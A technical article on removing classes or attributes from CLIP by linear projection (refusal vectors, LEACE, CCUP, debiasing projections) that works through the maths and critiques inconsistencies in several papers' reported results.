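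This expression equals 1 − (1 − λ)². It peaks at λ = 1 and is symmetric about that point, so λ = 0.5 and λ = 1.5 give identical classifiers. At λ = 2 it is zero, which restores the original classifier. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) identifies subtracting the component twice as a Householder reflection, which mirrors a vector across the plane perpendicular to **v**. Mirroring every image and every prompt preserves the angles between them. At λ = 3 the expression is −3, so the component along **v** counts four times as much as it did originally instead of being removed.

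The table compares the scores of the forget class *t* and a retained class *a* for a hypothetical image of *t*. The image embedding has a component of 0.3 along **v**, and the prompt embeddings for *t* and *a* have components of 0.10 and −0.05. Each cell lists the score for *t*, then the score for *a*. The scores are not divided by the length of the image embedding, since that would scale both equally.

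| λ | 2λ − λ² | Images and prompts edited | Images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | **0.280**, 0.250 | **0.280**, 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.258, **0.261** | **0.265**, 0.258 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.251, **0.265** | 0.250, **0.265** |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.258, **0.261** | 0.235, **0.273** |
| 2 | 0 | **0.280**, 0.250 | 0.220, **0.280** |
| 3 | −3 | **0.365**, 0.204 | 0.190, **0.295** |

Haruna and colleagues tried ten values of λ: 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. They report that forgetting peaks at λ = 1 and that stronger projection "paradoxically restores the original geometry", which they link to the high cosine between the two means. But the formula produces this reversal for any unit vector, even a random one, and for any model. The ten settings give only eight different classifiers, because λ = 2 gives the same classifier as λ = 0, and λ = 1.5 the same as λ = 0.5. They call the restoration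 partial, but at λ = 2 it has to be complete, with forget accuracy back at its starting value of 98.76% on ViT-B/32. In one sentence they write that forget accuracy falls beyond λ = 1, which contradicts both the formula and their own figure caption.

All this assumes that the sweep used the same λ for the prompts as for the images. Haruna and colleagues don't say so, and their written formula covers only λ = 1, but no other arrangement fits the curve they describe. If they had fully projected the prompts and varied λ only for the images, the prompts would have had no component along **v**, so changing λ would not have changed any label. If they had left the prompts unchanged, every score would have been a linear function of λ, so an image that started with the forget label and lost it could not have regained it at a higher λ. Forget accuracy could then have risen again by at most 1.24 points,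 the share of young women that the original model got wrong.

Editing only the images is better for adjusting λ. At λ = 1, editing the prompts as well makes almost no difference, because once the images have no component along **v**, the prompts' component along **v** no longer affects the score. The remaining effect comes from rescaling the prompts, which slightly raises the score of whichever prompt had the largest component along **v**. This will often be the forget prompt, as in the table, where its score rises from 0.250 to 0.251.

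With unedited prompts, values of λ above 1 push forget pictures further from the forget label but also push retained pictures towards it. If the two means have equal length, λ = 2 swaps them exactly. Gaintseva and colleagues describe this reflection as a way to replace a concept with its opposite inside a generative model. It works there because the edit changes the activations but not the layers that process them.

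### Null-space projection and LEACE

Researchers removed directions from word embeddings before anyone tried it on CLIP. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative null-space projection to hide gender. They trained a linear classifier to predict whether a word was male-biased, female-biased or neither, then projected all embeddings onto the classifier's null space, the set of vectors it scores as zero. They then repeated the process, training a new classifier on the projected embeddings each time, because one round is usually not enough when several directions may each carry part of the signal. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-biased from female-biased words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, about the same as guessing.

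*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) uses the difference between the class means, instead of a trained classifier, to find the direction to remove. Its method, Mean Projection, needed one projection where the iterative method needed 10 to 15. Mean Projection is the same as the refusal vector method at λ = 1 without the final rescaling.

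In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) show why one projection can be enough. They call a class linearly guarded if, for every convex loss function, no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than the best predictor that ignores the embedding. A linear predictor is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates plus a constant, and convex losses include the cross-entropy normally used to train classifiers. Their main theorem is that classes are linearly guarded if and only if they all have the same mean embedding.

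A linear predictor's average output on a class equals its output at the class mean. For a convex loss, the average loss is at least the loss at the average output (Jensen's inequality). So if all the class means are equal, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues show the converse for cross-entropy, that if no linear predictor beats a constant guess, the class means must be equal.

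With two classes, a linear map meets this condition exactly when it sends μ_f − μ_r to zero. The research group EleutherAI describes removing that direction as necessary and sufficient for linearly erasing a two-class concept.

Many maps satisfy the condition, and LEACE (Least-squares Concept Erasure) is the one that moves the embeddings least. Belrose and colleagues give an example with two classes, one containing the points (1, 2) and (−1, 0) and the other containing (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so **v** points along the second coordinate. Mean Projection sets that coordinate to zero, which moves the points by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE sets it equal to the first coordinate, which reduces the average to 1. Both maps hide the class, but LEACE moves the points less because it keeps the part of the second coordinate that can be predicted from the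 first.

Gaintseva and colleagues prove that plain projection is as good as LEACE when the embeddings have mean zero and spread equally in all directions. CLIP's image embeddings don't meet this condition. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2024) reports that they lie on an ellipsoid shell that is not centred at the origin. LEACE might therefore do less damage to the retained classes than the refusal vector does. It uses the same kind of labelled pictures but needs more of them, because it also has to estimate how all the coordinates vary together.

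LEACE's guarantee is exact only for the pictures used to fit it. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to CelebA, the face dataset Haruna and colleagues used, with four image encoders including CLIP ViT-B/32. They took CLIP's embeddings from just before its final projection. For each of 85 attribute pairs, they measured how often a linear probe ranked a face with the erased attribute above a face without it. The result was exactly 0.5, or chance, on the fitting pictures, and averaged between 0.538 and 0.554 on pictures of other people, depending on the encoder. The theorem covers only linear predictors, and a small neural network still reached at least 0.863.

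### Is perfect erasure impossible?

After the projection, ViT-B/32 still labelled 64.3% of the young women correctly. Haruna and colleagues attribute this to the cosine of 0.929 between the means. They cite *LEACE* as showing that perfect linear erasure requires the forget and retained directions to be orthogonal. They also announce a geometric proof that nearly collinear means put a lower bound on forget accuracy for any linear erasure method. They give no such proof in their discussion, where they say only that the result is "consistent with" the high cosine.

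*LEACE* states no such requirement. Its condition is that the two means be equal, and removing the refusal vector **v** meets it whether the cosine is 0.929, zero or negative, because the difference μ_f − μ_r is a multiple of **v**. The final rescaling to length one can separate the means again slightly, because it stretches embeddings that had a large component along **v** more than others. But it divides all of a picture's scores by the same number, so it doesn't change any label.

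A high cosine between the two means makes the edit smaller. Two means of equal length with a cosine of 0.929 are 21.7° apart, and removing **v** reduces the squared length of each by less than 4%.

The cosine also depends on where the origin is. CLIP's image embeddings are off-centre, as Levi and Gilboa found, so the means of any two large groups of pictures tend to point in similar directions. Subtracting the average embedding of all the pictures from each embedding would make the cosine between μ_f and μ_r exactly −1, but it wouldn't change how easy the pictures are to separate.

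The claimed lower bound also fails, because a linear map on the image embeddings can reproduce prompt erasure. The map uses a vector **b** whose inner product is 1 with the forget prompt **w**ₜ and 0 with each retained prompt. Such a vector exists unless the forget prompt is a weighted sum of the retained ones, which is very unlikely for four prompts in 512 dimensions. Replacing each image embedding **x** with **x** − (**x**·**w**ₜ)**b** sets the forget logit to zero and leaves every retained logit unchanged. This brings forget accuracy to zero, as prompt erasure does, but is no better than erasure at hiding the class from other prompts.

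### Why the prompts can still choose the forget label

Linear guardedness limits how well any linear predictor can tell the classes apart, whereas forget accuracy measures only how one fixed classifier performs on forget pictures. A classifier that labelled every picture "young woman" would have a forget accuracy of 100% without being able to distinguish young women from anyone else.

After the projection, forget and retained pictures have the same mean embedding, so each prompt's average score is the same for both groups. The forget prompt can still score higher than the others. If "a photo of a young woman" has the highest average score by a clear margin, most pictures in both groups will get that label. A newly trained classifier could correct for this with its bias terms, but CLIP's prompt matrix has none.

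The edit places every picture at position zero along **v**. Moving all the pictures to another position κ adds κ(**w**ₖ·**v**) to the score of each label *k*, which can change the labels they get. The class means stay equal, so linear guardedness is unaffected. But if the forget prompt has a larger component along **v** than some retained prompt, a sufficiently negative κ brings forget accuracy to zero. This edit isn't useful, because it would also give nearly every picture the same label, but it shows that forget accuracy can change greatly while the degree of linear erasure stays the same. A more informative test compares forget accuracy with the share of retained pictures that get the forget label, which Haruna and colleagues don't report.

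A classifier with several labels can also distinguish classes that have equal means. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives an example with four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane. If one class occupies two opposite quadrants and the other class occupies the remaining two, both can have their mean at the centre, and no linear predictor can separate them. A classifier with four labels, one per quadrant, still identifies the class perfectly, because choosing the highest score is not a linear operation, even though the scores are linear. CLIP also classifies an image by choosing the prompt with the highest score.

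The refusal vector makes the mean for young women equal to the mean for all retained pictures together, not to the mean for each retained class, so young women and old women can still have different means. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues warned of this in 2020, noting that a collection of biographies might be guarded for gender as a whole while gender remained recoverable from the nurses' biographies.

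Removing more directions would close this gap, but it would also harm the retained classes. Haghighatkhah and colleagues use *n* − 1 projections for *n* classes, which would be three for the four groups of faces. All four groups would then have the same mean, so no linear predictor could tell young women from the other groups, or tell those three groups from one another. Unlike the limit that Haruna and colleagues describe, this conflict between forgetting and retention is real, and it exists at any cosine between the means.

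## Computing a projection from class names alone

Computing the refusal vector requires photographs sorted by class. Without them, one can take a direction from CLIP's text encoder instead. Mishra and colleagues built CCUP on this idea. However, a prompt embedding is less specific to the class than the refusal vector. The refusal vector is a difference between two averages, so whatever the two groups of pictures share cancels out, while the embedding of "a photo of a Pekinese" includes everything the phrase has in common with "a photo of a toy poodle". Removing the embedding's direction also lacks LEACE's guarantee, since the average images of two classes can still differ in other directions.

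### The plain projection

Let T_f be a table whose columns are the unit-length prompt embeddings of the forget classes. To strip an image embedding **x** of everything these prompts can express, find the weighted sum of them that comes closest to **x**, and subtract it. The squared distance ‖**x** − T_f **c**‖² is smallest when the remainder is at right angles to every forget prompt:

T_fᵀ(**x** − T_f **c**) = 0, so **c** = (T_fᵀT_f)⁻¹T_fᵀ**x**

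The remainder is P**x**, where

P = I − T_f(T_fᵀT_f)⁻¹T_fᵀ

and I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists unless one forget prompt is a weighted sum of the others. Because the remainder is at right angles to the forget prompts, every forget logit is exactly 0.

With a single forget prompt **t**, P**x** is just **x** − (**x**·**t**)**t**. The logit of a retained label *k* becomes

**x**·**w**ₖ − (**x**·**t**)(**t**·**w**ₖ)

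The score of each retained label falls by an amount that grows with the similarity between its prompt and the forget prompt. In the three-image example used for the prompt edits, the prompt for *t* has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the prompt for *a* and 0.7 with the prompt for *b*. For image 1, the score of *a* falls to 0.25 − 0.28 × 0.9 = −0.002 and the score of *b* to 0.20 − 0.28 × 0.7 = 0.004. The table lists the scores of *t*, *a* and *b* before the final rescaling.

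| Image | Original | Prompt erasure | Plain projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, shows *t* | **0.28**, 0.25, 0.20 | 0, **0.25**, 0.20 | 0, −0.002, **0.004** |
| 2, shows *a* | **0.26**, 0.25, 0.19 | 0, **0.25**, 0.19 | 0, **0.016**, 0.008 |
| 3, shows *b* | 0.20, 0.19, **0.24** | 0, 0.19, **0.24** | 0, 0.010, **0.100** |

Image 1 now goes to the distant class *b* instead of the neighbour *a*. The same scores would result from leaving the images alone and editing the prompt matrix, because P**x**·**w**ₖ equals **x**·P**w**ₖ. The forget row would become zero, and each retained row would become **w**ₖ − (**t**·**w**ₖ)**t**. For a fixed list of labels, then, the plain projection is prompt erasure plus a further change to the retained rows. That further change is roughly the reverse of reweighting, because it subtracts the forget prompt instead of adding it. (A programmer who edits the rows this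 way shouldn't rescale them to length one afterwards. Rescaling would change the scores, and for the forget row it would mean dividing by zero.)

The subtraction can also make the model predict the forgotten label again. Suppose an image scores 0.30 for *t*, 0.25 for *a* and 0.20 for *b*. After the projection, *a* has −0.02 and *b* has −0.01, so *t* has the highest score at 0. The risk is greater than with prompt erasure because the projection itself lowers the retained logits to about zero.

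Published measurements suggest that this happens with real pictures too. *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports an average cosine of 0.20 between pictures and prompts for fifteen CIFAR-100 classes, and 0.26 when the prompt named the right class. *LoCo* (2026), a paper on recognising several objects in one picture, reports that CLIP's class prompts have an average cosine of 0.76 to 0.81 with one another, even for everyday categories. For an image of the forget class, projection would then lower a typical retained logit of 0.20 by about 0.26 × 0.78, or 0.203, to about −0.003. This is a rough estimate because the figures come from different datasets. With three or four retained labels, the logits could plausibly all fall below zero, but with a hundred, at least one will usually stay above it. Deleting the forget rows removes the problem, as it does with erasure.

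### Softening the projection

CCUP replaces the hard projection with a compromise. Let T_r hold the prompts of the retained classes as T_f holds those of the forget classes. Mishra and colleagues look for the *d* × *d* matrix M that minimises

‖M − I‖² + λ_f ‖M T_f‖² + λ_r ‖M T_r − T_r‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first term keeps M close to doing nothing. The λ_f term shrinks the forget prompts, and the λ_r term holds the retained prompts in place. The paper writes λ and μ for the two weights and W for the matrix. Its W is not the prompt matrix **W**. M is square and acts on image embeddings, and the prompts stay as they were.

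The objective is quadratic, so its minimum lies where the derivative is zero:

(M − I) + λ_f M T_f T_fᵀ + λ_r (M T_r T_rᵀ − T_r T_rᵀ) = 0

Collecting the terms that contain M gives

M = (I + λ_r T_r T_rᵀ)(I + λ_f T_f T_fᵀ + λ_r T_r T_rᵀ)⁻¹

The identity matrix inside the bracket guarantees that the inverse exists, even if two forget prompts are identical. With *d* = 512, a laptop computes M in a fraction of a second.

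```
fit(F, R, lf, lr):              # prompts as columns, each of length one
    A = I + lr * R * transpose(R)
    return A * inverse(A + lf * F * transpose(F))

edit(X, M):                     # X: image embeddings only
    for each row x of X:
        x = normalize(M * x)
```

For one forget class and λ_r = 0, the formula reduces to M = I − λ_f/(1 + λ_f) **t** **t**ᵀ, which multiplies the forget logit by 1/(1 + λ_f). Half of the logit remains at λ_f = 1, and about 1% remains at λ_f = 100. As λ_f grows without limit, M approaches the plain projection.

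With many forget classes, λ_f has to be larger than this suggests. If any two of 48 forget prompts (40% of the 120 breeds in Stanford Dogs) have a cosine of 0.8, most of their length lies along one common direction, roughly "a photo of a dog", and the remainder distinguishes the breeds. The matrix T_f T_fᵀ stretches the common direction by 1 + 47 × 0.8 = 38.6 and the breed differences by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If T_f T_fᵀ stretches a direction by *s* and λ_r = 0, M multiplies that direction by 1/(1 + λ_f *s*). The last column of the table gives the forget accuracies that Mishra and colleagues measured on Stanford Dogs with λ_r = 1, starting from 80.38%.

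| λ_f | Common part left | Breed differences left | Forget accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 83% | 40.2% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 33% | 29.6% |
| 100 | 0.03% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The two figures of 4.8% in the last row agree by coincidence. At λ_f = 1, the map removes nearly all of what the breeds share, both forgotten and retained, but little of what tells the forgotten breeds apart. For CCUP to forget individual breeds, λ_f must be well above 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the typical cosine between forget prompts. Anyone can compute ρ from the class names before choosing λ_f.

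The retention term works less directly than it appears to. All three terms of the objective describe what M does to prompts, but the classifier applies M to images. If λ_r = 0 the difference doesn't matter, because M is symmetric and M**x**·**t** equals **x**·M**t**. Once λ_r is positive, M is generally not symmetric, and an M that sends the forget prompt to zero can still leave images with a forget logit. In the three-image example, λ_f = 100 and λ_r = 1 give these scores:

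| Image | *t* | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, shows *t* | 0.006 | 0.003 | **0.008** |
| 2, shows *a* | 0.020 | **0.034** | 0.022 |
| 3, shows *b* | 0.053 | 0.058 | **0.137** |

Image 1 is still assigned to the distant class. Image 3 keeps a forget logit of 0.053, and would keep 0.050 however large λ_f became. This may partly explain why a larger λ_r weakened forgetting in the experiments. With λ_f fixed at 100, raising λ_r from 1 to 10 and then 100 raised forget accuracy on Stanford Dogs from 7.6% to 15.6% and then 18.3%.

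### What CCUP did on eight datasets

Mishra and colleagues removed 20 to 40 per cent of each dataset's classes at once. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and its first four rows are for ViT-B/32. AWA2 covers 50 kinds of animal, and CUB covers 200 bird species.

| Dataset | Share forgotten | Forget accuracy | Retained accuracy | Retained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 40% | 83.76 → 0.00 | 95.13 → 94.44 | 0.7 |
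| Oxford Flowers | 40% | 71.80 → 0.00 | 70.50 → 69.10 | 1.4 |
| Stanford Cars | 40% | 82.23 → 0.38 | 81.45 → 75.42 | 6.0 |
| Stanford Dogs | 40% | 80.38 → 0.00 | 60.18 → 50.30 | 9.9 |
| AWA2 | 20% | 89.64 → 0.00 | 92.49 → 88.32 | 4.2 |
| CUB | 25% | 40.94 → 0.00 | 38.50 → 25.60 | 12.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 25% | 55.40 → 9.32 | 53.80 → 48.60 | 5.2 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 40% | 60.50 → 8.25 | 58.70 → 52.23 | 6.5 |

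ViT-B/16 behaved much the same on the first four datasets, with retained losses of 0.5, 1.2, 5.4 and 8.0 points.

On the two ImageNet subsets, 8% to 9% of the forget-class pictures kept their label. This may be because Mishra and colleagues had first fine-tuned CLIP on these datasets for a few epochs, so that it had seen every class. Fine-tuning usually draws pictures closer to their own prompt, which raises the forget logit. A higher forget logit means a larger subtraction from every retained logit, so the forget class can win more easily with a score near zero. The fine-tuning also means that these two results are not data-free in any practical sense.

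Mishra and colleagues compared CCUP with five other methods, several of which train on images or adjust weights. CCUP had higher retained accuracy than all five on each of the eight datasets. On Stanford Dogs, for instance, the best of the five had a retained accuracy of 39.50%, and Kravets and Namboodiri's text-image space adaptation had 15.92%.

The five comparisons did not include prompt erasure, which is the most important one. Deleting the forgotten breeds from the label list would bring forget accuracy on Stanford Dogs to zero and leave retained accuracy at 60.18% or higher. The same holds for every row of the table, so on a fixed label list erasure beats CCUP on both measures without lowering retained accuracy.

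The case for CCUP therefore depends on its effect on prompts outside the list. Because it changes the image embedding, it also lowers the scores of those prompts, including synonyms. For the dog picture in the first worked example, the plain projection cuts the score of "a photo of a puppy" from 0.869 to 0.068. But it also cuts "cat" to −0.099 and "car" to −0.169, so "puppy" still scores highest. The experiments on CCUP use only the class names on each dataset's own list, so they don't show how often this happens in CLIP.

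Forgetting only three classes did little damage elsewhere. When ViT-B/32 was made to forget Pekinese, toy poodle and Scotch terrier, its accuracy on these breeds fell from 70.8% to 0%. Accuracy fell from 68.4% to 68.1% on Stanford Cars, from 94.5% to 94.1% on Caltech101, and from 70.6% to 69.3% on Oxford Flowers. Across four such trials on each of the two models, no other dataset lost more than 2.3 points. This is a lenient test because it mostly measures whether forgetting three dog breeds harms the recognition of cars and flowers. It leaves out the retained breeds, which were most at risk.

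### Why breeds and bird species suffer most

High cosines between prompts do no harm by themselves. If every retained prompt had the same cosine with the forget prompt, all retained logits would fall by the same amount, and no picture would move from one retained label to another. The damage comes from differences between those cosines. Suppose a picture shows class *k*, and its closest rival is *j*. The projection reduces the lead of *k* over *j* by

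(**x**·**t**)(**t**·**w**ₖ − **t**·**w**ⱼ)

Ren and colleagues found that CLIP's median lead on CIFAR-100 is only 0.005, with smaller leads between classes of the same family. For a picture with a forget logit of 0.20, a lead of 0.005 disappears once *k* is 0.025 closer to the forget prompt than *j* is.

Both factors in the formula are large for classes that closely resemble a forgotten class. If CLIP must forget the toy poodle, a picture of a miniature poodle will have a high score for the "toy poodle" prompt, and the "miniature poodle" prompt will be among the closest to that prompt. The score for "miniature poodle" therefore falls more than the score for "Saint Bernard". In Caltech101, few retained classes closely resemble a forgotten one.

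Forgetting many related classes at once adds to the problem. *LiteEmbed* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2026) analysed CLIP's prompt embeddings with principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the embeddings vary along them. The first direction separated broad categories, such as cats from cars, while the fourth mainly separated breeds within a category. Retained breeds probably differ from one another in much the same ways as forgotten breeds, such as size and coat. If so, a projection strong enough to remove those differences from the forgotten breeds will also make the retained breeds harder to tell apart.

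Oxford Flowers is an exception to this pattern. It is as fine-grained as Stanford Dogs, yet it lost only 1.4 points. Flower names such as "gazania" and "trumpet creeper" have no words in common, so their prompts may be further apart than those for dog breeds or car models. Mishra and colleagues don't report the cosines that would settle this.

### Ablations, and figures that don't agree

Mishra and colleagues also removed one term of the objective at a time. The table gives retained accuracy in per cent.

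| Terms used | Stanford Cars | Stanford Dogs | Caltech101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before forgetting | 81.45 | 60.18 | 95.13 |
| Identity and forgetting | 68.50 | 42.5 | 88.6 |
| Forgetting and retention | 75.1 | 47.6 | 92.7 |
| All three | 75.42 | 50.30 | 94.44 |

Forget accuracy stayed below 1% throughout. The version without the retention term is the paper's closest test of the plain projection, and it lost 17.7 points on Stanford Dogs. The retention term recovered 6 to 8 points on each dataset, while the identity term added 0.3 to 2.7. It is unclear how the version without the identity term was computed, since the matrix to be inverted has no inverse without that term: fewer than 200 prompts can't span 512 dimensions.

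These results are hard to reconcile with the tests of λ_f and λ_r. On Stanford Cars, raising λ_r from 1 to 100 lowered retained accuracy from 80.6% to 78.5%. If the retention term adds 6 to 8 points, a larger λ_r should have raised it.

Both series of tests include the setting λ_f = 100 and λ_r = 1, but their results differ. Forget accuracy is 4.8% in one and 7.6% in the other on Stanford Dogs, and 7.5% and 5.3% on Stanford Cars. CCUP is deterministic, so the same classes and settings should give the same numbers. Neither series reproduces the main results. Retained accuracy on Stanford Dogs stays between 56.7% and 58.9% in every test, well above the 50.30% in the main table, and forget accuracy never reaches zero. The main results must come from a different setting or choice of classes, which the paper doesn't specify.

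The starting accuracies differ as well. In the main table, both the forgotten and the retained car models start above 81% on ViT-B/32, so overall accuracy on Stanford Cars must also start above 81%. In the trials with three forgotten classes, that overall accuracy is between 66.8% and 68.4% before any editing. Several of the competing methods have the same starting accuracies on ViT-B/16 as on ViT-B/32. On CUB, these methods start from a retained accuracy of 34.43%, while CCUP starts from 38.50%. Part of CCUP's lead there comes from its higher starting accuracy, though it also lost less, 12.9 points against 15.5 for the text-image space adaptation.

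None of this changes the main finding that forget accuracy collapses and similar classes lose accuracy as a result. But differences of a few points between methods or settings are weak evidence.

The tests suggest a way to use CCUP with less loss of retained accuracy. At λ_f = 100 and λ_r = 1, Stanford Dogs lost 1.3 points of retained accuracy and kept a forget accuracy of 5% to 8%. In the main results, forget accuracy was zero and the loss was 9.9 points. If the two are comparable, eliminating the last few points of forget accuracy reduced retained accuracy by more than eight additional points. An operator could use the milder setting and delete the forget prompts from the list, which would eliminate the remaining forget accuracy without further reducing retained accuracy. The operator would need to monitor retained accuracy on the classes most closely related to the forgotten ones, rather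 than the average.

### The same projection as a cure for bias

Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) used the formula for P on CLIP before anyone applied it to forgetting. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* aimed to stop irrelevant attributes such as gender from affecting CLIP's predictions. The method puts the embeddings of prompts like "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female" into the columns of a matrix and projects them out of the class prompt embeddings, leaving the image embeddings unchanged. The prompts it projects out are not class labels, and the goal is for CLIP to still recognise every class, equally well for men and women.

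Their main test was classifying hair as blond or dark in CelebA portraits, where hair colour is correlated with gender. They measured accuracy for whichever of the four combinations of hair colour and gender had the lowest. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, the plain projection lowered this worst-group accuracy from 75.9% to 61.4%, although average accuracy rose from 82.3% to 86.4%. With ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy fell only from 72.8% to 71.1%. The ResNet-50 result is uncertain because all three figures in that entry also appear under ViT-L/14 for a different dataset, which looks like a copying error.

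Chuang and colleagues attribute the weak results to prompts that describe the attribute imperfectly. Their remedy uses pairs such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", which should coincide once gender is gone. They add a penalty on the distance between the two embeddings of each pair and obtain another closed form:

P* = P (I + (λ/*n*) Σ (**z**ᵢ − **z**ⱼ)(**z**ᵢ − **z**ⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹

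where the sum runs over *n* pairs. The inverse shrinks directions along which the pairs differ, in the same way that CCUP shrinks forget prompts. With it, the worst-group accuracy of ResNet-50 rose to 82.2%.

Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* that projecting out whole prompts removes content the user wants to keep. "A photo of a male doctor", for example, contains "doctor" as well as "male". Their method removes only the differences between prompts, such as "male doctor" minus "female doctor", and removes them only partly. On COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, the share of captions for which CLIP ranked the right picture among its first five fell from 83.8% to 74.5% with the plain projection and to 81.1% with their method. In the image generator Stable Diffusion, which uses a CLIP text encoder,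 the share of pictures that showed the gender named in the prompt fell from 75.4% to 53.4% with the plain projection and to 74.6% with their method.

CCUP has a similar problem with dog breeds, and the same remedy could work in principle. One could project out the difference between the forget prompt and a neighbour, **t** − **a**, instead of the forget prompt **t** itself. In the three-image example, this gives *t* and *a* the same score, halfway between their old ones, and leaves the score for *b* unchanged. Image 1 then scores 0.265 for *t*, 0.265 for *a* and 0.20 for *b*. Once the forget row is deleted, image 1 is classified as the neighbour *a*, and images 2 and 3 get their correct labels. After the edit, CLIP can no longer tell the forgotten class from its neighbour by these two prompts, but it is no worse at recognising dogs. None of these papers tests this method for forgetting a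 class, and with dozens of forgotten breeds, the neighbours would need to be chosen carefully.

### Adding synthetic pictures

A prompt covers only a small part of a picture's embedding. If the cosine between them is 0.26, removing the prompt's direction takes away 0.26², or about 7%, of the embedding's squared length. *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* (2026), a method for image and audio classifiers, assumes that the features of a forgotten class lie almost wholly along the direction to be removed, and that those of other classes lie almost at right angles to it. In CLIP, by contrast, a picture's cosine with its matching prompt is only slightly higher than with an average prompt, at 0.26 compared with 0.20.

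In *Selective, Controlled and Domain-Agnostic Unlearning in Pretrained CLIP*, Mishra and colleagues try to cover more of the image embedding space. For each forget class, they synthesise an image whose embedding is as close as possible to the prompt's. They then stack the prompt and image embeddings, two vectors per class, and use singular value decomposition to compute an orthonormal basis U of their span. The projection is I − UUᵀ, which equals the plain projection computed from the larger set of vectors.

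The artificial picture may add less than the method needs. It is optimised to bring its embedding as close as possible to the prompt's, whereas photographs of the class have a cosine similarity of about 0.26 to the prompt. The better the optimisation works, the less the picture adds to what the prompt already supplies.

The main tests used PACS, which has seven classes in four styles. Unlearning three of the classes in every style reduced CLIP's accuracy on them from between 93% and 100% to 22.5% on photographs, 20.1% on art paintings, 18.4% on cartoons and 17.6% on sketches. Random guessing among the seven labels would be right 14% of the time. Accuracy on the other four classes changed by less than one percentage point.

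The remaining forget accuracy understates how often the model still chooses a forgotten label. After an exact projection, all three forgotten prompts tie at zero on every picture, so one of them can win only if all four retained labels score below zero. If ties break evenly, a forget accuracy of 18% to 23% means that 53% to 68% of the pictures still got one of the three forgotten labels. With only four retained labels, it is plausible that all of them score below zero that often.

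Results on DomainNet, however, cast doubt on whether the projection was exact. Mishra and colleagues forgot 20 of 40 classes in six styles. An exact projection would leave the 20 forgotten labels tied, and a guess among them would be right 5% of the time, but forget accuracy was 6.1% on photographs and 10.0% on infographics. The classifier's prompts may have been worded differently from those projected out. Retained accuracy also fell more on DomainNet, by between 4.6 points on sketches and 14.7 on infographics.

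A variant of the method forgets a class in one style only, such as dogs in sketches but not in photographs. It optimises the artificial pictures for that style and applies the projection only to pictures in that style. All others go through the original model. When CIP had to forget three PACS classes in photographs, accuracy on those classes in photographs fell from 100% to 5.0%. Accuracy in the other three styles didn't change, because the system was given the style of each picture and applied the projection only to photographs. The result therefore doesn't show how well the projection separates a sketched dog from a photographed one. In practice the operator would need a reliable style detector, and anyone who could get a photograph mislabelled as a painting would get the original model's output.

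In one table, accuracy on sketches fell from 90.7% to 85.9% when CLIP was made to forget every class in art paintings, although the procedure as described should leave sketches untouched.

Mishra and colleagues also plotted the projected embeddings with t-SNE, which displays high-dimensional data in two dimensions, and found that images of the forgotten style still formed clusters. They argue that the clusters reflect only local geometry and that the model can no longer use them. This holds for the original prompts, which score zero, but a classifier trained afterwards on the projected embeddings might still be able to use them, since well-separated clusters are what such a classifier needs. *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* similarly criticises projections applied at the time of use because they leave the network's parameters unchanged, and its internal features still encode the class.

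## Making the change part of the weights

An operator can run a projection as a filter, a few lines of code that edit each embedding after CLIP produces it, or store the change in the model's weights. Both give the same labels on the operator's own server, and the filter is easier to adjust or switch off. The choice matters when the operator shares the model, because recipients can delete the filter. Storing the change takes more work the deeper into the model it goes. Multiplying one matrix takes a moment, while retraining layers in both encoders needs a graphics processor and some tuning.

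OpenAI published the original CLIP, so neither option stops anyone from downloading it. Editing the weights therefore achieves more when only the owner has the unedited weights, as with a CLIP that a company fine-tuned on its own pictures.

### Folding a projection into the last layer

Let **h** be the 768 features that ViT-B/32 computes for an image just before its last step, and let A be the 512 × 768 matrix that maps them into the shared space. The filter computes P(A**h**), which equals (PA)**h**, so the operator can store PA in place of A. CLIP normally scales A**h** to length one before filtering, but skipping that step doesn't change the result, because the filter scales its own output to length one.

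The same step works for the refusal vector at any λ and for CCUP's matrix M. Mishra and colleagues describe CCUP as a change to the final projection layer, but their algorithm multiplies each finished embedding by M. LEACE is harder to build into the weights because it subtracts an average embedding before projecting. This adds a constant, and the last step of CLIP's vision transformers has no constant term to hold it.

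```
fold(A, M):                  # M: any d x d edit, such as P
    return M * A

fold_transposed(A, M):       # if the code stores A with d columns
    return A * transpose(M)
```

OpenAI's code uses the transposed layout, so the edit must be transposed too. Skipping this step doesn't matter for P, which is symmetric, but it gives the wrong result for CCUP, because its M is generally not symmetric. As a quick check, the folded model and the original with the filter should produce the same embeddings for a few pictures, up to rounding.

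Folding leaves **h** unchanged, so a recipient who reads the features one step earlier gets exactly what the original model computed. The recipient can also retrain the matrix. *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024) adapts CLIP to new tasks by fine-tuning only this matrix on a few labelled images, with a penalty that keeps it close to the pretrained version. Someone with a few images of the forgotten class could try the same procedure to restore the class.

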